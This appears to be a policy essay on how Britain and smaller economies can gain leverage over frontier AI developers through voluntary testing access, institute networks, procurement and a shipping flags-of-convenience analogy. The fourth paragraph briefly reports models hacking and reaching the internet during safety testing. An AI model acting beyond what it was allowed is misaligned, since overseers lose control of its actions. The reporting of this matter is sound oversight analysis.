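Britain has gained influence over frontier developers by being useful to them. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the technology department, DSIT. No statute entitles it to see a model or delay a release, and Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update!* (2026) found that a year of government promises had produced little binding AI law. Developers give the institute access voluntarily and get expert testing, and perhaps some goodwill, in return.

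With that access, the institute has learned a good deal about other countries' models. It estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, which raises annual growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. Although the institute doesn't build frontier models, it was able to find that they were becoming dangerous faster than it had expected.

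However, Britain is an unusually favorable example. Google DeepMind is based in London, though its parent company is American, and few smaller economies could hire as many specialists as Britain.

Testing can also cause harm. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered cases from the institute's own work. Nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, and the researchers weren't sure when one agent understood that its actions were real. A small country that wants to sell frontier testing would first need secure facilities.

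When access is voluntary, a developer can withhold a model. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before launch, according to the Financial Times, which called this a first for a major model. Similar American organisations did get access, according to ITPro. Anthropic has not explained its decision, and British officials fear that American developers are turning protectionist (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

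The EU has also had trouble getting access to models. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to Mythos after it found flaws in software that European banks rely on (The Next Web). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got the model in September, five months after Anthropic announced it, while OpenAI gave the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). This suggests that access still depends heavily on the company. The Commission's new power to demand access to models might change that, but it belongs to the AI Office, and no smaller economy has a similar power.

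### The network of institutes

Britain's institute belongs to an international network that governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members, most of them smaller economies, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare methods and run joint tests.

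Members of the network don't have to accept each other's test results. Accepting them would often have little legal effect, because countries such as Britain and Singapore have no law requiring frontier models to pass a test. The network is therefore much weaker than an adequacy decision or the Swiss agreement on product testing, which replace a legal requirement in the importing market.

Institutes also have to settle technical differences in how they test models before they can rely on each other's work. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Because the model was already public, the exercise avoided the harder question of how to get access to unreleased models from developers.

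Sharing test results would help smaller economies most. If ten institutes each wanted two weeks with a model before its launch, a developer might refuse most of them, but it would be more likely to accept one test by a body that all ten trusted. However, a full report on how a model hacks is close to a set of instructions for hacking, so governments may not want to share it even with allies. Testers from smaller economies might find it easier to work for the EU directly, because the Commission plans to use outside scientists and specialised safety firms, according to Bertuzzi.

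### Sites, purchases and joint demands

A country with cheap electricity and spare land can attach conditions to a data centre, such as strong protection for any model weights stored there, visits by inspectors and notice of large training runs. Its bargaining position is best when electricity is scarce elsewhere. It has less bargaining power before construction, when the developer can still go to another country. Once the developer has spent tens of billions of dollars on the site, it can't easily leave, but other developers will notice if the government then adds new demands.

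Austria's proposal that the EU host Anthropic is the clearest attempt by a government in 2026 to attract a frontier developer. A host this eager to attract a company is in a weak position to make demands of it.

Governments also buy AI, and unlike the bank, they have a reason to care about harm to strangers. Suppose a smaller economy spends $50 million a year on AI licences and offers to pay 10% more for models whose developers publish independent tests for dangerous capabilities. The extra $5 million is too little to change what a frontier developer does. Ten such countries buying together would offer an extra $50 million a year, which could at least pay for the tests.

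Joint rules would have more force than joint purchases. Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have a little over 300 million people, not far short of the United States. If they all required the same incident reports and the same access for testers, a developer that refused would lose five rich markets. They would first have to agree, and then withstand the kind of pressure from Washington that persuaded Canada to drop its digital services tax. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter's signatories want the EU to back it. The EU is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations (Uuk).

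### Flags of convenience

A state that earns money from approving AI also has a reason to approve too much of it. Shipping has long had this problem. A ship follows the safety and labour law of the country where its owner registers it, and the owner can choose almost any country. Panama began to attract foreign owners in the 1920s, and today Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage. An American company runs Liberia's registry from Virginia. Critics call such registries flags of convenience, because a country that collects fees from foreign owners may not inspect their ships closely.

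Something similar could happen with AI if foreign governments agreed to accept a small state's approvals. Suppose a country of five million people charges developers $2 million to approve a frontier model, and a lenient check adds a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected damage is $100 million, but if it fell evenly on the world's eight billion people, the approving country would bear only about $62,500 of it. Paid certifiers have a similar conflict of interest, but a government can withdraw their licences, and no higher authority can do that to a state.

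No country appears to sell approvals of this kind yet, and foreign governments have not given them the legal recognition that would make them worth buying. Exporters want that recognition, but it would also create a market for lenient approvals.

Port inspections are the main reason to think the problem is manageable. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports under the Paris Memorandum. Inspectors detain ships that fail, and the authorities put each flag on a white, grey or black list based on its record over three years. Ships rated high-risk, partly because of their flag, can expect an inspection about every six months, compared with every two or three years for low-risk ships. Repeated detentions can get a ship banned from the region's ports. Registries therefore have a commercial reason to get rid of bad ships.

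Some flag states did improve. The *Erika*, a tanker registered in Malta, broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. Malta was on the black list in the early 2000s and on the white list by the end of the decade. EU pressure before Malta joined in 2004 probably explains part of the improvement. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have also spent years on the white list.

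The remedy has limits. The worst ships avoid ports with strict inspectors, as many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil now do. An AI model is harder to keep away than a tanker, because someone can use it to attack a country where the developer has never sold anything.

An AI version would need a large market willing to check the testing done by smaller countries. The EU's AI Office could retest a sample of the models that a foreign institute had passed, and publish how often it disagreed. Testers can buy access to a released model like any customer, but they need the developer's help, or a legal power to demand it, to see what the model does without its safeguards. If developers with approvals from countries with reliable institutes faced fewer checks in Europe, a strict approval would be worth more than a lenient one, and a smaller economy could earn money by testing for dangers that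 no bank would pay to prevent. The EU has only 36 people to evaluate models, so it would struggle to run such a scheme now.
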